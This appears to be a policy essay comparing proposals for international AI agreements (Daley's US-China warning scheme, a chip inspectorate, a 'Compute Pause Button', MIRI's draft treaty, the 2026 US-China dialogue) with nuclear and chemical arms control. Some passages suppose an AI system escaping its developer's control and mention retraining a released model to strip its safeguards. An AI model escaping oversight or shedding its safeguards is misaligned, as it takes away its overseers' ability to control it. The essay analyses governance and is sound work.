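
Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and summarised why critics find such lessons unhelpful. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, and progress is fast and unpredictable. Experts also disagree about the risks, and no AI equivalent of Hiroshima has settled that disagreement.

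*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara 2024), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that some experts consider nuclear analogies an irrelevant distraction from the new rules AI needs. It cites *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI*, an article by Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the British think tank Chatham House. On this view, there is little hard evidence that AI could end human existence, and talk of nuclear weapons draws attention away from more realistic dangers, such as failures in AI systems that run national infrastructure.

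Hatz and McNamara both see value in the analogies. McNamara wants to borrow more from arms control, including the moral taboo against nuclear weapons and the practice of rivals reducing risks step by step. Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even where AI differs, because it offers concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

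If discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI counts in the analogy's favour, almost any comparison would be useful. Hatz gives a good reason to study nuclear history, but does not give, or claim to give, a reason to copy the IAEA.

The critics' objections also weaken some comparisons more than others. The chemical industry is private and its products are everywhere, yet it has inspectors, so private ownership and widespread use are weaker objections to the chemical model. The speed of change in AI is a problem for all three models.

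### Parity and decisive advantage

Even if frontier AI perfectly matched one of the three technologies in technical terms, rivals might not want a treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles in 1972, their forces were roughly equal and each could destroy the other, so a few more missiles would have gained either side little. A country leading in AI might expect to gain much more by staying ahead. Daley argues that if a large enough lead gave one country a lasting monopoly, that country would have no reason to warn its rival about its training runs, however much the rival wanted a warning.

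Nuclear history gives this argument some support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other. The bans on chemical and biological weapons did not need parity in the same way, but the governments that accepted them mostly thought they could do without the weapons. The leading AI powers are unlikely to think they can do without AI.

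In Coe and Vaynman's model of secret arming, a decisive advantage could rule out a deal even with perfect monitoring. In the earlier example, the weapon improved the cheat's prospects by 3, and a deal needed an 81% chance of detecting secret work. With the other numbers unchanged, the required chance reaches 100% when the gain is about 3.5. Everything in dispute, now and in future, was worth 20, so a gain of less than a fifth of the total is enough to rule out a deal. Even perfect monitoring can fail because the cheat has a 10% chance of finishing the weapon in the first period, before the other side can respond.

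If faster detection cut the chance of finishing first from 10% to 5%, the two sides could keep a deal with a prize of up to about 7. This is a good reason to monitor runs while they are under way, as Daley recommends, though doing it well may be expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars trying to get around verification.

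*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a substitute for parity. As Hatz explains, the proposal is that rivals' ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure would deter them from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI. But a government must know about a project to sabotage it in time, so this deterrence also depends on monitoring.

It is far from certain that a lead in AI would be decisive. Followers have recently been only months behind, although the gap might widen if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Daley thinks a limited agreement between the United States and China is most plausible while neither can be sure that a lead will last. Each might then accept some monitoring to avoid being surprised by the other.

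The leading government might also fear its own technology. In the 1970s, each superpower mainly feared the other's missiles, but a government that thought its own AI might escape its control would have a reason to slow down even if it were far ahead. McNamara suggests that great powers could build on a basic shared interest in not endangering humanity. That would work only if the leading government took the danger seriously, and experts still disagree about how large it is.

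## What have proposals for AI agreements taken from each treaty model?

Few proposals for AI agreements copy a single treaty. In its draft agreement, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) models the main prohibition on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the monitoring of chip factories partly on the INF Treaty, and the challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The proposals are easier to tell apart by who checks compliance: two rivals, an international inspectorate, two leading states that others join later, or nobody.

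### Two rivals warn each other

Daley describes an imaginary agreement between the United States and China to test ideas, and does not recommend using it directly. The two governments agree on a threshold for training compute. Anyone in either country may plan a training run above it only if they declare the run in advance and let monitors follow it.

The agreement therefore doesn't limit how capable a model may become. It is closer to the American and Russian practice of announcing missile launches than to SALT I. Daley admits that a warning is less valuable than a cap on capability, but neither side has to stop developing AI to get the warning.

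Both governments would require their laboratories, cloud providers and large data centres to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow extract of these records and compare it with chip inventories. If the two did not match, the secretariat could request managed access to the site. The governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and how to respond, for instance by toughening inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

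The missile treaties had no such secretariat. Its purpose here is presumably to keep raw data away from the rival's intelligence services.

Daley doubts that this would be enough, because secrecy, uncertainty and demands for access reinforce each other. Suppose each data centre reports its total computation every month. A foreign intelligence agency combines these totals with power use, satellite images and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. The laboratory's government then insists on reporting one figure for the whole country. Opponents of the agreement point out that this figure could conceal a forbidden run split among five companies. To win them over, the other government demands detailed logs from every site, which would reveal more than the monthly totals did.

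Better analysis might reveal the split run without the detailed logs, but spies could also store the reports and examine them again later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore judge each disclosure by the most anyone might ever learn from it.

How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision, because no measurement can settle it. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the test left. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions that favoured cheating, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be. A compute threshold would lead to the same dispute over how small a hidden training run monitors must be able to catch, how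 reliably and how soon.

Daley suggests that the two sides agree on a list of plausible cheating methods and test the monitoring against them before their positions become fixed. An international group of seismologists and other scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. For AI, he wants short rounds of testing that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists could begin unofficially.

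The history of missile inspections gives some reason to think governments can escape the loop. The superpowers could not agree on a handful of visits in 1963, but their inspectors eventually counted warheads. Those weapons changed slowly, however, so a procedure that both militaries had come to accept could last for years. An AI secretariat might have to renegotiate its procedures whenever a new chip or training method appeared.

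### An inspectorate for chips

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early case for learning from international inspectorates. They describe how the IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the other 22 by election, with regional balance in mind. An AI body would also have to give the leading powers enough influence without shutting everyone else out. It could attract members by sharing safe AI applications, just as the IAEA and the OPCW help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry.

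Some proposals for AI agreements also examine the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods by consensus. Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the group's control lists. If a list of AI chips were subject to the same rule, any member could block updates to it, and the list would soon be useless.

The 2024 study left the powers of an AI body for future work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme, a "Compute Pause Button" with controls at several points in a chip's life. Governments would limit how many advanced chips factories produce and who may buy them. A global registry would record where the chips went, and sellers would have to check their customers' identity, as banks do. The chips would be designed not to exceed a set amount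 of computation, or would need a renewable licence to keep running. Auditors would later compare the registry with the chips' logs.

The limits inside the chip matter because a large cluster can finish a training run between inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures common in regulatory proposals, 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. A cluster running at that rate would complete that training run in about 28 hours. A typical chemical plant might wait years for its next inspection, and inspectors on that schedule would have almost no chance of arriving during the run.

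As training became more efficient, an expert panel would lower the ceiling. The panel could use a broad set of capability tests to decide by how much. If a new model matched the previous best score with a third of the compute, the panel might cut a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

One proposal compares enforcement to taxation, where employers withhold tax before workers are paid and the authorities later collect from anyone who paid too little. Licences would stop most forbidden training runs beforehand, and regulators would fine offenders or seize their chips afterwards. This works against a company whose government wants to enforce the rules. It does not work against a government that is secretly running the forbidden project, because that government will not penalise itself and no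 international authority exists to do so.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others have suggested an "IAEA for AI". The main weakness of this model is enforcement. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. In Iran's case, an exiled opposition group exposed the secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations led to the 2015 deal.

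Thirteen years passed between the exposure and the deal. Developers of open-weight AI models have recently caught up with the frontier in well under a year, so an AI inspectorate that relied on the same process would usually act too late.

Wasil still thinks inspectors are useful, since other governments need evidence they can trust before they act. He expects compliance to vary with politics, and thinks an agreement could work without being permanent. He has in mind proposals to concentrate the most dangerous AI research in one international laboratory and forbid it elsewhere. The inspectors would have to hold off rival projects only until the laboratory had learned to control advanced AI. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the inspectors might not be able to hold off rivals for long enough.

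### Two leaders first, everyone else later

MIRI, a research institute, fears that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks) would cause human extinction. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States alone stopped AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft agreement therefore starts with those two countries and aims to bring in all other countries.

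MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the central rules:

- A training run above 10²² operations needs approval, and monitors follow it.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Nobody may train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must move to a monitored site.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the ceiling. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute would make a model dangerous.

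The limit on clusters helps enforce the ceiling on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision. Sixteen of them running at half speed would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, but only two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²². A small group could therefore exceed the threshold outside a monitored site, but would have great difficulty exceeding the ceiling.

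Before a training run above 10²² operations, the developer would send its code, its data and an estimate of the computation to a new technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The technical body could examine the model at agreed stages and pause the training if it found something alarming. It would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient.

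An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would supervise the technical body and decide unanimously, which is a serious weakness when one of them is suspected of a violation. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, the Council approves challenge inspections, so either government could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. No single state can do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's fallback is for both governments to keep using their own intelligence services, as the parties to the missile treaties did.

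A party accused of a violation would have five days to answer. If the Council confirmed a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could also take targeted cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence, in an emergency or after other methods had failed. Enforcement would therefore not depend on the UN Security Council, but a threat to bomb a data centre is much more credible against a small country than against China or the United States.

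Leaving the proposed agreement would take twelve months' notice, compared with about three months for the main arms treaties. During that year, the other parties could try to make sure the departing state did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and that state would have to cooperate. Neither superpower seems likely to cooperate after deciding to leave.

Other countries would join because they came to share the concern, wanted access to permitted AI or feared sanctions. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank, doubts that such negotiations would succeed. He argues that Russia, Europe and perhaps India would not want to leave the talks to the United States and China, and that each extra participant would make agreement harder. He also thinks that governments do not yet understand AI well enough to set lasting thresholds, and that China might propose limits that mainly hurt the United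 States. He would rather strengthen existing treaties such as the BWC. That might help against AI-designed pathogens, but it would not address an AI system that its developer could not control.

MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting two governments change the thresholds quickly. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advised against starting with smaller steps because the danger was already too great. The November 2025 version moved away from a highly centralised international body and added a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels and announce major training runs to each other, much as in Daley's example. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had tested ways to verify compliance.

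A conference republished *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in July 2026, and the abstract still says that the political will does not exist.

### Dialogue and voluntary promises

The measures governments have agreed to are much closer to the BWC's confidence-building measures. On 24 September 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and China calls it the AI Dialogue. The two governments also agreed to set up a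 channel for reporting AI incidents.

The United States and China did not publicly explain what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff and an agreed threshold for alerting the other side. Without those company reports, a government could have no information to share when the other side called.

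The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wanted the November round to go further. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it suggested that the two sides agree on deadlines for reporting, what information to share and what would happen if one of them failed to report. Agreed consequences for not reporting would make the channel stronger than the BWC's forms, which many parties never file. The account also wanted to involve more countries.

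The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had narrower aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted to share methods of testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

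Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the United States and China had confirmed another round of talks for 27 November. On 30 November, Washington warned American companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing", according to India TV's *China hits back at US over warning to American firms*. By then the talks had produced a plan for a channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons, but no known limit on AI training or right to inspect.

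In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, six technology companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to keep them from hacking other systems. The accord binds no states. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists three further layers of oversight: an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a committee of the company's board reads both reports and makes the company fix any problems.

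On paper, the accord involves more checking than the BWC, under which nobody audits laboratories. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the committee that must act on a bad report belongs to the company that caused the problem. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for firms that did not sign. That could eventually matter in an American court, but it would do little to reassure China about American laboratories.

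By early December, no audit under the accord was publicly known. Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and its first meeting was due in the last week of October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by around 1 February 2027.

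### A model from a third country

Suppose a company outside the United States and China rents 700 H100 chips for a month. At half their peak speed, they perform about 9 × 10²³ operations, just below MIRI's ceiling. The company also trains its model on answers from a stronger one, so the model is more capable than expected for its compute. It turns out to be very good at hacking, and the company publishes the weights.

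For comparison, assume that Daley's agreement and the pause button both set their threshold at 10²⁴ operations, and that the country has joined every agreement open to it.

| Design | What it would detect | When | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daley's two-party warning | The published model | After publication | The United States and China, using powers from outside the agreement |
| Compute Pause Button | The chips and the customer, but no violation | Before training | The expert panel, by lowering the ceiling for later runs |
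| MIRI's draft | The training run | Before training, because it exceeds 10²² operations | American or Chinese inspectors, by refusing approval; the technical body, by pausing the run |
| US-China dialogue and White House accord | The published model or an attack that uses it | After publication | Any government that chooses to act; the company has promised nothing |

MIRI's draft does best because it starts monitoring at 1% of the compute it forbids, so a company could escape monitoring only by staying below that level. The other designs could also add a lower threshold for declarations, just as the CWC requires plants to report at smaller quantities than those that trigger inspections.

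The articles that MIRI summarises regulate training, chips and research, but do not mention publishing the weights of a permitted model. An inspector might therefore approve a training run because it was small enough, without asking whether the weights would be published. It would be safer to ask this before approving any run.

If the country had not joined, the advantage would shrink. MIRI's technical body would track new chips and could block further shipments there, but it would have no inspectors at the site. Members could use force only with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and a training run below their own ceiling would be weak evidence. Daley says a real version of his agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. The United States already tries to control some of this capacity without a treaty. Its rules on Chinese firms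 that rent chips in Southeast Asia show that an exporter can restrict chip use in a third country, although they do not target a local company that trains its own model.

None of the designs could reverse a public release of the weights. MIRI's limit on clusters would not stop people from running the model either, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can run one as large as Amazon's Ergo. Users could also retrain the model on such a cluster for two weeks, perhaps to remove its safeguards, without reaching the monitoring threshold.

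The head of MIRI's proposed technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. The lower thresholds would constrain the next developer, but in the meantime somebody might use the published model to attack a Chinese hospital from a server in the United States. If the two governments had set up the September incident channel by then, Washington could at least use it to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered the attack.
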